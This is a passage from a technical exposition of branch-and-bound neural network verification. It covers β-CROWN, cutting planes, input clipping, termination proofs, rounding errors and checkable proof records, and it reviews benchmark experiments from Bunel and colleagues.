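| β-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 118; 3% | 78; 2% | 5.7; 0% |

The first two rows come from earlier papers, so differences in hardware may account for part of the gap. Timeouts count as 3,600 seconds, so three unsolved properties on the Base network contribute 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average. The number of subproblems processed per second shows the change in method more directly. On the Base network, β-CROWN with filtered smart branching processed about 1,760 per second, while BaBSR took more than two seconds for each one.

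Speed also makes the global lower bound more useful when the search doesn't finish. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, β-CROWN proved robustness for 70.5% of 200 images, taking 21 seconds per image on average. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, a relaxation that can be tighter but takes far more computation, proved robustness for 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

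### Cutting planes

Multipliers work for any linear constraint, including constraints that tighten the relaxation itself. A cutting plane is an inequality that excludes some points of the relaxation but nothing the network can do. The joint constraint derived earlier for the running network is an example:

h1 + h2 − (z1 + z2)/2 ≤ 1.

Adding β × (left-hand side − 1) to g = 2.6 − h1 − h2 gives a valid lower bound on g for any β ≥ 0. For β between 0 and 1, the backward pass turns the sum into 0.6 + β − x1, so the bound is −0.4 + β. At β = 1, the ReLU outputs cancel and the bound equals the exact minimum of 0.6, without splitting or solving an LP.

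*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the backward pass to cuts that combine the inputs and outputs of units in any layers. A split constraint is the special case in which the cut contains a single z. The paper's method, GCP-CROWN, also accepts cuts on the 0-or-1 variables δ from the exact encoding. Many standard integer programming cuts need these variables, which earlier versions of the backward pass had eliminated.

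The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver. Zhang, Wang and colleagues turn off its branching and run it on the CPU to find cuts while branch and bound runs on the GPU. CPLEX works on the original problem, so its cuts are valid in every subproblem. Because the cuts arrive gradually, GCP-CROWN reverses the search order of Bunel and colleagues. When more subproblems are open than fit in a batch, it processes the ones with the largest lower bounds first and leaves the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

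GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties in the benchmark above, with average times of 4.1, 3.0 and 3.9 seconds on the three networks. On the Base network, it needed 2,581 branches on average, down from 208,018 with β-CROWN. The two methods share their code, so the difference comes from the cuts and the order in which GCP-CROWN uses them. Most of the time saved on the Base network came from the three properties on which β-CROWN had timed out.

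On a harder set of 30 properties, GCP-CROWN proved 23 according to the paper's table and 22 according to its text. The best entrants in the 2021 competition had proved 11, hence the paper's claim that GCP-CROWN proved twice as many. A newer version of Venus2, a verifier that adds its own cuts to a mixed-integer solver, proved 17. Cuts can increase the time per image. On one CIFAR-10 network, GCP-CROWN proved 48.5% of images in an average of 58 seconds, while β-CROWN proved 46.5% in an average of 32 seconds.

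### Clipping the input box

Cuts and split multipliers tighten the final bound, but to save time verifiers usually reuse the intermediate bounds computed before the first split, as BaDNB does. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens these intermediate bounds with linear constraints that the verifier has already computed.

One source of constraints is the linear lower bound a·x + c on the output. The property is proved wherever this function is positive, even if the bound for the whole box is negative, so only inputs with a·x + c ≤ 0 need more work. On the running network, the function for the whole box is 0.6 − x1, so every input with x1 below 0.6 is safe.

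The method cuts the box first and then applies the parent's constraint to both halves. After a cut at x1 = 0, the half where x1 is at most 0 contains no input that still needs checking, so the verifier discards it without computing a bound. The other half shrinks to the strip where x1 is between 0.6 and 1. There z1 and z2 range from −0.4 to 2, which gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (2x1 + 0.8)/1.2.

The right-hand side is at most 2.333, so g is at least 0.267 and the property is true. This proof needs two bounds, while the earlier one with input splits needed five.

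In general, Zhou and colleagues shrink the box one coordinate at a time. If a_i is positive, a·x + c ≤ 0 implies

x_i ≤ (−c − Σ m_j)/a_i,

where m_j is the smallest value of a_j x_j in the box and the sum covers all the other coordinates. If a_i is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. For one constraint, the result is the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear functions for the hidden units on the smaller box. On a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, this takes about 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a new backward pass for every intermediate bound can take 10 seconds.

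ReLU splits give constraints on the input in the same way. If a split requires z ≥ 0 and a stored linear function of the input is an upper bound on z, that function must also be at least 0. In the example with x + 0.5, the constraint x ≥ 0 shrinks the box to [0, 1], and plain CROWN then gives a bound of 0.5 without a multiplier.

Keeping only a box loses information when a constraint cuts through it diagonally. A slower version, complete clipping, applies the constraint itself to a unit's limits. Finding the minimum of a·x + c subject to g·x + h ≤ 0 needs only one multiplier, and the dual objective

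(a + βg)·m − Σ |a_j + βg_j|ε_j + c + βh

is concave and made of straight pieces in β. It changes slope only where β = −a_j/g_j for some j, so sorting these values is enough to find the maximum exactly. In the example with x + 0.5, the only such value is β = 1. With several constraints, the method improves one multiplier at a time. On a GPU, one round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for the LP solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations, and the errors were similar. For networks with many unfixed ReLUs, Zhou and colleagues apply complete clipping only to the units with the highest BaBSR scores.

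The next table shows the total number of subproblems and total time for three benchmarks that use input splitting. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so they are less comparable than the other two columns.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Box clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million; 115 s | 66.4 million; 98 s | 5.3 million; 84 s |
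| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million; 281 s | 2.6 million; 150 s | 1.5 million; 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million; 1,581 s | 2.3 million; 1,166 s | 2.1 million; 2,846 s |

The 96% reduction in subproblems that the paper highlights is for the controllers, where total time fell by only about a quarter. On NN4Sys, complete clipping left 7% fewer subproblems than box clipping but took more than twice as long. Across the three benchmarks, the verifier proved only one more property with clipping than without it.

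The gain was larger on two stability proofs for a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish either proof within three days. With box clipping, it finished the smaller proof in 58 hours, using 2.6 billion subproblems. Complete clipping reduced the time to 22 hours and the number of subproblems to 1.1 billion. It finished the larger proof only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

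For image classifiers, where the verifier splits on ReLUs, Zhou and colleagues combined complete clipping with β-CROWN and with BICCOS, a more recent method that uses cutting planes. They ran all four versions on the same hardware. The table shows how many properties each version proved, and its last column gives an upper limit on how many could be true.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | With clipping | Upper limit |
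|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 residual networks | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping also works on networks that are not piecewise linear, because it can use a linear constraint from a split on any activation. On a set of vision transformers, it raised the share of properties proved from 59% to 61% and halved the average time per proved property.

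On some networks, all of these methods still leave images undecided. On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN proved 46.5% of images robust in 2021, GCP-CROWN proved 48.5% in 2022, and BICCOS with clipping proved 51.5%. Attacks showed that at most 65% of the images could be robust, so 13.5% were neither proved robust nor refuted.

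## The output interval and what the answer guarantees

A proof in canonical form needs only a lower bound on the output, but the survey's version of BaB estimates both the minimum and maximum of a single output y. It then compares this range with an interval of permitted outputs.

### Enclosing both ends of the output range

BaB keeps two numbers for each end of the range. The outer one comes from a relaxation, so it lies at or beyond the true end. The inner one is an output that the network produced on an actual input, so it lies at or inside the true end. For the minimum and the maximum of y, this gives

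L_out ≤ min y ≤ L_in and U_in ≤ max y ≤ U_out.

Liu and colleagues call the outer numbers approximated bounds and the inner ones concrete bounds. To estimate the minimum, their program takes these steps:

1. Compute L_out for the whole box with the triangle relaxation. Run the network on three points and set L_in to the lowest output.
2. Stop if L_in − L_out is at most a tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise take the box with the smallest relaxed bound and bisect it along its longest edge.
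4. For each half, compute new limits on the hidden units by interval arithmetic, solve the triangle LP, and run the network on three points in that half.
5. Lower L_in if one of these outputs is lower. Keep the half only if its relaxed bound is below L_in.
6. Set L_out to the smallest relaxed bound on the list and return to step 2.

This is the earlier search loop in optimisation mode. A second run with the signs reversed estimates the maximum. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory publishes the program in a package for the Julia language. According to the *Solvers* page of the package's documentation, the default tolerance is 0.1 and the default LP solver is the free program GLPK.

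The running example network, y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between −1 and 1, has the output range [−2, 0]. BaB finds the maximum without branching. The relaxation gives y an upper bound of 0, because neither ReLU output can be negative, and the network outputs 0 at the centre of the input box.

The minimum takes longer. One of the three points is (1, 1), where y is −2, so L_in is exact from the start. But the relaxed bound is −3, so the program cannot yet rule out a minimum below −2. It cuts towards the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) until the gap is at most 0.1. If it cuts x1 whenever two edges are equally long, it stops after 25 boxes with L_out at about −2.083. This proves that the true range contains [−2, 0] and lies inside [−2.083, 0].

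### The three checked points

The three points are the centre of the box, the corner with every input at its lower limit, and the corner with every input at its upper limit. A box with d inputs has 2^d corners, so BaB checks 2 of 4 on the running network and 2 of 32 on an ACAS Xu network. Liu and colleagues describe the choice as heuristic.

This choice of points works poorly on a network that computes −|x1 − x2| on the same square. The minimum is −2, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but all three points lie on the diagonal where x1 = x2, so L_in is 0. The relaxed bound for the whole square is exactly −2, so the entire gap of 2 comes from the choice of points. The program has to keep splitting the square just to find a better input. In a square of side s at the corner (1, −1), all three points give −2 + s, so halving s halves the error.

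A bad choice of points never causes a false proof, because the points only affect the inner bounds. It makes verification slower, and it can leave a violation unreported.

### Holds, violated and unknown

Once both searches have stopped, BaB has an inner interval [L_in, U_in] and an outer interval [L_out, U_out]. It uses a rule that Liu and colleagues first state for Sherlock, another verifier in their survey with a one-dimensional output set:

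- The answer is "holds" if the permitted interval contains the whole outer interval.
- The answer is "violated" if either end of the inner interval lies outside the permitted interval.
- Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

The first condition is safe because the outer interval contains every output the network can produce. The second is safe because each end of the inner interval is the output of a known input, which the program returns as the counterexample. These are the answers for the running network at the default tolerance:

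| Permitted interval | Is the property true? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| [−2.5, 1] | yes | holds |
| [−1.5, 1] | no | violated, at (1, 1) |
| [−2.05, 1] | yes | unknown |

In the last row, the limit of −2.05 falls between −2.083 and −2. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search would stop after 33 boxes with L_out at about −2.042, which would settle the answer as "holds".

A false property can also get the answer "unknown". With the network −|x1 − x2| and a tolerance of 0.1, the search stops when L_in, the lowest output found so far, reaches −1.9375. If the permitted interval is [−1.95, 1], this value is inside it, but the true minimum of −2 is not. When the final gaps are within the tolerance ε, "unknown" means that one end of the true range is within ε of a limit of the permitted interval, on either side of that limit. The tolerance is in the units of the output, so multiplying the last layer's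 weights and bias and the permitted interval by 10 gives an equivalent property that is less likely to end in "unknown" at the same tolerance.

BaB estimates the output range before comparing it with the permitted interval. This wastes work if the user wants only a verdict. For [−1.5, 1], running the network on (1, 1) already refutes the property, but the program still creates all 25 boxes. For [−2.5, 1], a search in decision mode could stop after five boxes for the lower limit and one for the upper, because the relaxed bounds on the two quarters are exactly −2.5. Liu and colleagues make the same point about Sherlock, which would be faster if it checked only whether a violation exists. However, the user can reuse BaB's range estimate for other permitted intervals.

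### Two flaws in the printed program

The code that Liu and colleagues print for this rule reverses the first comparison. BaB and Sherlock call the same function, so the mistake affects both. As printed, the function returns "holds" when the outer interval extends beyond the permitted interval at both ends. For the running network and the permitted interval [−1.5, −0.5], it would return "holds" even though the network produces −2 and 0, which are both outside it. For [−2.5, 1], it would return "unknown". The equation in the text is correct, so this looks like a slip in the listing, but a verifier that copies the listing would be unsound.

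A less serious flaw appears when the list of boxes becomes empty. L_in is then the exact minimum, because the search has ruled out anything lower, but the printed program returns the value of L_out from before the last cut. For example, suppose two ReLUs both receive x, between −1 and 1, and y is the first output minus the second, so y is always 0. The relaxation puts y between −0.5 and 0.5. A cut at x = 0 fixes both ReLUs in each half, which makes the bounds exact and empties the list, but the program still reports an outer interval of [−0.5, 0.5]. Even with the reversed comparison corrected, it would answer "unknown" for the permitted interval [−0.1, 0.1], although the search has proved the property. Returning L_in as both bounds when the list is empty would fix the problem.

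### The example in the software documentation

The introductory page of SISL's *NeuralVerification.jl* package demonstrates BaB on a small network with one input. The input ranges from −1 to 1 and the permitted outputs from −1 to 70. BaB returns "violated" and the input 1.0, which is one of the three points it checks first because it is the upper end of the input range. This example is the best case for that choice of points, because with a single input they include every corner of the input range.

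The same package's manual, also by SISL, describes a network of the same name with one hidden layer of two units. Its example uses the solver MaxSens, which cuts the input range into small cells and bounds the network's output over each one by interval arithmetic. With the permitted interval widened to [−1, 100], MaxSens returns "holds". If both examples load the same network, its output at 1.0 must lie between 70 and 100.

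"Violated" means different things for BaB and MaxSens. When BaB returns "violated", it also returns an input that anyone can run through the network to check the result. MaxSens returns "violated" when its overestimate of the possible outputs extends beyond the permitted set, which can happen even when the property is true. MaxSens is therefore incomplete under the survey's definition.

SISL's manual uses "satisfied" for a property that holds, while Bunel and colleagues call a verification problem satisfiable if a counterexample exists. In their result plots, "SAT" therefore marks the false properties and "UNSAT" the true ones.

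### Why BaB is marked both complete and incomplete

The survey's table of methods lists BaB as incomplete, but SISL's list of solvers describes it as "sound and complete". Bunel and colleagues, who invented the method, cover only complete algorithms in their paper.

The survey is right about its own program, because a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and BaB returns it for [−2.05, 1]. SISL's label doesn't fit the published rule, and the same page marks Sherlock, which uses that rule with the same default tolerance, as incomplete. Bunel and colleagues describe a different procedure. In decision mode, their search continues until it finds a counterexample or has discarded every subproblem, so it does not need to return "unknown".

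If ε were set to 0 to make the survey's program complete, the program would never stop on the running network, because the relaxed bound on a square of side s at the corner (1, 1) is −2 − s/2, which is below −2 for every square. Liu and colleagues say that all the methods in their survey terminate, which is true of BaB because its tolerance is positive. Whether the procedure of Bunel and colleagues is complete in the useful sense depends on whether it always finishes, and this differs between ReLU splits and input splits.

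### Why ReLU splitting always ends

If N ReLUs are unfixed at the start, each path contains at most N splits, so the tree has at most 2^(N+1) − 1 subproblems.

It remains to show that the verifier can close every subproblem at the bottom of the tree, where all ReLUs are fixed. There the LP's constraints describe exactly the inputs in the box that put every ReLU in its assigned state, and its objective is the network's actual output on those inputs. This leaves three cases:

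- If the LP has no solution, no input produces this combination of states, and the verifier discards the subproblem.
- If the minimum is positive, the subproblem contains no counterexample, and the verifier discards it.
- If the minimum is 0 or less, the LP's solution includes an input on which the network really produces that output, so a strict property is false. For a non-strict property, an output of exactly 0 is allowed, and the verifier discards the subproblem unless the minimum is negative.

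The argument does not depend on the margin. For example, the property y ≥ −2 holds for the running network with a margin of exactly 0. The five ReLU subproblems from the earlier proof are enough to prove it, since all three at the bottom of the tree have a minimum of −2. They also refute the strict property y > −2. The argument also works with max-pooling if a split creates one case for each term that could be the largest, because the number of cases is still finite.

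How the verifier obtains upper bounds matters here. reluBaB samples inputs at random, but the counterexamples to y > −2 all lie on the edge x1 = 1, which a random point in the square hits with probability 0. If the verifier ignores the LP's solution, it ends up with a subproblem that it cannot discard, refute or split. BaBSR avoids this by running the network on the input from the LP's solution.

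Completeness also depends on the bounding method. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier work, including both papers by Bunel and co-authors, usually took completeness for granted. It fails if the bounds ignore the split constraints, as plain backward passes do, because the verifier then never detects that a subproblem is empty. The LPs of Bunel and colleagues include these constraints, so their ReLU-splitting methods avoid this failure.

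### Why input splitting needs a margin

The same argument doesn't work for input splits, because a box can be cut forever. Input splitting still ends because the bounds become more accurate as the boxes shrink. Suppose that, for some constant C, the lower bound on every box whose longest edge is w lies at most C·w below the true minimum on that box.

For the running network, C = 1 is enough. The gap in a triangle is at most −ul/(u − l), which is never more than (u − l)/4. On a box with longest edge w, the input of each ReLU has a range of at most 2w, so each ReLU contributes an error of at most w/2. With two ReLUs, the bound is off by at most w. In deeper networks, each layer can widen the ranges by at most a constant factor, so some C still exists, though it may be large. The argument assumes that the verifier rebuilds the triangles for each box.

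Let m be the margin, the true minimum of the canonical output f over the whole box. If m is positive, a box with longest edge w has a lower bound of at least m − C·w. The verifier therefore discards every box whose longest edge is shorter than m/C. With the longest-edge rule, it only ever cuts edges of length m/C or more, which leaves pieces no shorter than m/(2C). Boxes that don't overlap and aren't too small can only fit into the original box a limited number of times. If the original edges are w_1 to w_d, the final number of boxes is at most the product over all inputs of

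max(1, 2C·w_i/m).

For the property y > −2.6 the margin is 0.6, so this limit is (4/0.6)², or 44 boxes, though the actual proof ended with three. Once every factor exceeds 1, halving the margin multiplies this worst-case limit by 2^d, which is 4 for the running network and 32 for an ACAS Xu network.

If m is negative, the property is false and the search has to reach a counterexample. Assume that it always takes the box with the smallest lower bound, as Bunel and colleagues do. Some box on the list contains the input with the lowest output, and its lower bound is at most m. The box that the search takes next has an even lower or equal bound, so its true minimum is at most m + C·w. A piecewise linear network also has a limited slope. If f changes by at most K·w within a box of longest edge w, then every output in the chosen box is at most

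m + (C + K)·w.

Once w is small enough, this is negative, and any point the verifier checks in that box is a counterexample. Only finitely many larger boxes exist, so the search reaches such a box after finitely many steps.

This argument depends on the order of the search. A network's output might touch 0 in one corner of the box and be negative somewhere else. Near that corner, the relaxed bound may stay slightly below 0 however small the boxes are. A depth-first search that enters the corner can keep splitting boxes there forever and never reach the counterexamples. Taking the box with the smallest bound first avoids this, and so does a first-in-first-out queue.

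When the margin is exactly 0, input splitting can run forever, whatever order it uses. For the property y ≥ −2 on the running network, the lower bound on the square at (1, 1) stays below 0 however small the square is, so the verifier can't discard the square. It can't find a counterexample either, because none exists. Bisection with triangle bounds alone therefore never terminates, though ReluVal's monotonicity check would settle this property.

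ReLU splitting settles every property if the LPs include the split constraints and the verifier runs the network on the LP's solution, as BaBSR does. BaB, which cuts the longest edge, settles every property with a nonzero margin. Neither method is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time. Bunel and colleagues set a two-hour limit for most of their experiments, so those runs can end in a timeout instead of the survey's "unknown".

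### Wrong answers from rounding and tolerances

These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and solvers accept solutions that only approximately satisfy the constraints. Floating-point arithmetic can make a verifier report that a false property holds or that a true one fails. The survey by Liu and colleagues does not cover this effect.

False counterexamples are the easier kind of error to notice. Bunel and colleagues traced those on the vehicle collision data to the large constants in the mixed-integer encoding. When a ReLU is inactive, δ should be 0, so that the constraint h ≤ uδ forces its output h to 0. But a mixed-integer solver typically accepts any δ within about 0.00001 of a whole number. If u is 10,000, the solver can treat a δ of 0.00001 as 0 while h is 0.1. With l = −10,000, the remaining constraints allow this even when the ReLU's input is −5 and its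 true output is 0. Later layers can magnify the error. With u = 10, the same tolerance would allow an h of only 0.0001. Tight intermediate bounds therefore improve numerical accuracy as well as speed.

A constant that is too small does more harm. NSVerify, a mixed-integer verifier in the survey's package, uses a single constant for all ReLUs. SISL sets it to 1,000 by default, remarking that this "should be large enough to avoid approximation error". If a ReLU's input reaches 1,500 somewhere in the box, its output should also be 1,500, but the encoding limits it to 1,000, so the solver never considers the inputs that would push it higher. If the only counterexamples are among those inputs, NSVerify answers "holds" for a false property. Computing a valid limit for every unit removes this risk.

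Bunel and colleagues checked every counterexample that a solver returned. If it was invalid, they counted the property as unsolved, even when the property really was false. This affected BlackBox, their simplest baseline, which passes the network's equations directly to the solver Gurobi. On the collision data, BlackBox returned invalid counterexamples only for false properties, so its verdicts in those cases were still correct.

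Reluplex made a worse mistake on the TwinStream data set, where it reported counterexamples to several true properties. Each network in this data set contains two identical copies of a smaller network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a positive constant. The result always equals that constant, so the property being checked, that the output is positive, is true for every network. Bunel and colleagues don't identify the cause of the error.

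### Making a lower bound safe

Running the network can confirm a claimed counterexample but not an answer of "holds", because that answer depends on every lower bound the verifier used to discard a subproblem.

An LP solver stops when its solution satisfies the constraints and the optimality conditions to within a tolerance, often around one millionth. The minimum it reports can therefore be slightly too high. If the true minimum of the relaxation is −0.0000001 and the solver reports 0.0000001, the verifier discards a subproblem that it should have split. Requiring a larger bound, for example at least 0.001, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a small violation of the constraints can change the objective a lot when the weights are large.

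Duality offers a better solution, because any permitted multipliers give a valid lower bound. A verifier can take the multipliers that the LP solver returns, reset any that have the wrong sign to 0, and recompute the bound from them. The bound is then still valid, though the solver's inaccuracy makes it slightly looser. The only remaining source of error is the recomputation, which consists of additions and multiplications. The verifier can do these in exact fractions, or round every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

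The backward passes of α-CROWN and β-CROWN already compute their bounds this way, but rounding errors in the pass can still make a bound invalid. The method proves a property only if the pass accounts for rounding or the bound exceeds 0 by more than the largest possible rounding error.

### Proofs that another program can check

The same multipliers let users check a proof without trusting the verifier that found it. The verifier can record the tree of splits and, for each discarded subproblem, the multipliers that prove its bound. A second, much simpler program then checks that the discarded subproblems together cover the original box and that each bound follows from the listed inequalities.

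The complete record for the property y > −2.6 on the running network has three entries. As before, z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, h1 and h2 are the ReLU outputs, and g = 2.6 − h1 − h2.

| Subproblem | Limits on h1 and h2 | Limits on the inputs | Bound on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 | h1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/3, h2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/3 | 2/3 times x1 ≤ 0 | 1.267 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | h1 = z1, h2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2 | 3/2 times x1 ≤ 1, 1/2 times x2 ≤ 1 | 0.1 |
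| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | h1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2, h2 = z2 | 3/2 times x1 ≤ 1, 1/2 times −x2 ≤ 1 | 0.1 |

The checker verifies the second entry by adding the two limits on h1 and h2, then using the two limits on the inputs to show that the sum is at most 2.5. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its cuts or found the fractions 3/2 and 1/2. A mistake in the splitting rule, the LP solver or the GPU code can produce a record that fails the check, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false property.

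The sloping limits on h1 and h2 depend on the limits on z1 and z2, so the record has to justify those too. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic is enough. In deeper layers, each intermediate bound needs its own multipliers, unless the checker can recompute it with little computation. If the verifier reuses one set of intermediate bounds for the whole tree, the record has to justify them only once. Recomputing them for every subproblem gives tighter bounds but makes the record much longer.

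The main practical obstacle is the size of the record. In a binary tree of splits, about half the subproblems are discarded, and each of these needs an entry. A search as large as the quadrotor proof described earlier, which had 2.6 billion subproblems, would therefore need more than a billion entries. Exact arithmetic on fractions is also slow, because the numerators and denominators grow with every layer. However, a checker can process the entries independently and does not need to search.

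A counterexample needs no such record, since the input itself is the proof.

### The network on paper and the network that runs

Even a proof in exact arithmetic applies only to the mathematical function that the weights define. The deployed network also rounds, and its result can depend on the order of its additions. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A program that computes

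(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216

therefore gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets the correct answer of 1. If a network's output contained such a sum, a verifier could correctly prove that the exact output is always above 0.5, and the deployed network could still output 0.

Trained networks rarely contain numbers of such different sizes, and their error is usually small. In single precision, summing the 784 weighted pixels of a digit image causes an error of at most about 0.005% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. Each later layer adds its own error and passes on earlier errors. If an analysis shows that the total can't exceed some number r, proving f > r in exact arithmetic guarantees that the deployed network's f is positive. A property whose margin is smaller than r may hold in exact arithmetic but fail for the deployed network.

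Different software and hardware can also round differently, so two copies of a network with the same weights may give different answers for an input close to the boundary. The organisers of the 2026 verification competition settle which copy counts for a refutation by rerunning counterexamples in a fixed software environment. An equivalent step for a proof is to bound the rounding error for every order of operations that the deployed software might use, or to fix the order and verify that exact program.

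## What the experiments measured

The worst-case limits on the size of a search tree are far too large to predict how long a real proof takes. Bunel and colleagues argue that a meaningful comparison of verifiers for an NP-complete problem has to be experimental. Their experiments, from 2018 and 2020, are dated because they used small networks and a single processor core. They still help explain the method, because several of the verifiers they compared differ in only one part.

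### The design of the 2020 study

Bunel and colleagues ran their tests on six data sets, two of which, PCAMNIST and TwinStream, they built themselves. CollisionDetection comes from the work on Planet and ACAS from the work on Reluplex. The other two are image classifiers trained with Wong and Kolter's method for provable robustness on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Data set | Properties | Inputs | Network |
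|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | 6 | hidden layers of 40 and 19 units, with max-pooling |
| ACAS | 188 | 5 | 6 layers of 50 ReLUs |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | 5 to 784 | 2 to 7 layers of 10 to 100 units |
| Reduced Robust MNIST | 1,200 | 784 | convolutional, 1,226 ReLUs |
| Robust MNIST | 1,000 | 784 | convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs |
| TwinStream | 81 | 5 to 25 | 2 to 5 layers, two identical copies |

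Each run used one core of a desktop processor and 20 GB of memory, with a limit of two hours per property, or one hour for the two image classifiers. Besides Reluplex and Planet, the baselines included BlackBox and MIPplanet, both of which pass the whole problem to Gurobi. MIPplanet encodes the problem exactly with binary variables and takes its bounds on the hidden units from the triangle relaxation.

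Reluplex and Planet solve their linear programs with the free solver GLPK, while all the other methods use Gurobi, which may be faster. However, Reluplex and Planet have the advantage of being written in C++, while Bunel and colleagues wrote their own methods in Python. A gap in running time between Reluplex and BaBSB therefore reflects the solver and programming language as well as the algorithm. Comparisons among BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB better isolate the effect of the algorithm because all three use the same solver and language.

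### Small networks

On CollisionDetection, most methods solved every property within about 10 seconds. Planet, Reluplex and MIPplanet were extremely fast, and reluBaB was much slower. The network has only 59 hidden units, so solving LPs for tighter bounds probably took more time than it saved by reducing the number of splits.

On the deeper ACAS networks, Reluplex, the best of the baselines, solved 149 of the 188 properties (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour, and it reached 79.26% in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took. Planet refuted none of the false properties, as one might expect, since it reports a counterexample only after it has assigned a state to every ReLU.

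BaB differs from BaBSB only in how it chooses the coordinate to cut, and this accounted for a significant part of the gap between BaBSB and the baselines. BaB and reluBaB performed similarly, so splitting on inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference. But reluBaB did far better than Planet, which splits ReLUs in the same way and uses the same relaxation but does not rebuild it for each subproblem.

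Rebuilding takes time. Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per subproblem on 20 of the ACAS properties. The last column shows the two-hour limit divided by that time.

| Method | Time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | 2.11 s | 3,400 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |

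Planet processes about 1,200 subproblems in the time BaBSB takes for one, and Reluplex processes six. BaBSB is faster overall only if its search tree is smaller than theirs by more than these factors, and on ACAS it usually was. BaBSB also visited about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB, and its running time was lower by nearly the same factor because the two methods take similar time per subproblem. Trying all five coordinates adds only ten fast backward passes to a subproblem that may already need hundreds of LPs.

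Tree size also helps with the solver problem, because a faster LP solver would let Reluplex visit more subproblems per hour without changing how many the proof requires. If Gurobi made Reluplex ten times as fast, BaBSB would still reach 79% about ten times faster.

Tight bounds helped the mixed-integer solver as well. On ACAS, the solver was much slower when its bounds on the hidden units came from interval arithmetic instead of LPs. It was also somewhat slower when a single constant replaced each unit's separate lower and upper bounds.

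### Image networks

The properties of the two digit classifiers allow each pixel to change by between 0.11 and 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bunel and colleagues first screened the methods on the smaller network, using the properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds and giving the other methods the same limit. Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify solved none of them. BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet.

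Solving LPs probably slowed reluBaB. Recomputing every intermediate bound can take more than a minute on this network, so reluBaB may have reached the time limit after one or two subproblems. BaBSB also solves these LPs and has 784 coordinates to try before each cut. Planet and Reluplex divide a ReLU exactly as BaBSR does, so Bunel and colleagues attribute BaBSR's success to its score and its early discovery of counterexamples. However, the screening round favoured MIPplanet because it contained only properties that were easy for MIPplanet, and a short time limit most disadvantages methods that do a lot of work per subproblem.

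The full test compared BaBSR, MIPplanet and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich. Like MIPplanet, ERAN solves mixed-integer problems, but it computes its intermediate bounds differently. MIPplanet used BaBSR's fast intermediate bounds in this test to make the comparison fair.

On the network with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR was much faster than MIPplanet on easy properties. Its advantage shrank as the properties became harder, and MIPplanet solved slightly more of the hardest ones, particularly the true ones. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR clearly beat MIPplanet at every level of difficulty, and by the widest margin on false properties. ERAN came last on the smaller network and second on the larger.

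Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's score becomes unreliable deep in the tree, after many splits. On the smaller network, BaBSR can solve about 21,000 subproblems in an hour, so it would have time to reach that depth. On the larger network, they give the time per LP as more than 2 seconds in one place and more than 5 in another, which allows at most 1,800 or 720 subproblems in an hour, so the search would end before the score becomes unreliable. This explanation fits the results but remains a conjecture, because the two networks differ in much more than search depth. If it is right, BaBSR's lead on the larger network would shrink with a longer time limit or faster LPs.

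### Twin networks

A TwinStream network adds a constant margin (1, 10 or 100) to the difference between two identical copies of a small random network, so its output always equals the margin. The property is still hard for a verifier to prove because the relaxation does not capture that the two copies always give the same output.

The smallest such network has one ReLU in each copy:

f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + m, with x between −1 and 1.

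At x = 0 the triangle relaxation lets the second ReLU output 0.5 while the first outputs 0, so the lower bound is m − 0.5. If the verifier splits on the first ReLU but keeps the old limits of −1 and 1 for the second, neither part's lower bound improves, because x = 0 belongs to both parts and the second triangle still allows 0.5 there. Solving an LP for new limits would show that the second ReLU is also active when x ≥ 0, and one split would then be enough.

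BaBSRL, which solves these LPs for one layer, did better than BaBSR, which solves none of them, and reluBaB, which solves them all and spends too much time doing so. BaB and BaBSB were the slowest. For most properties, large parts of the box have outputs well above 0, and a verifier can discard them early. Here the output is m everywhere, so the verifier has to keep splitting every box where the relaxation error is m or more.

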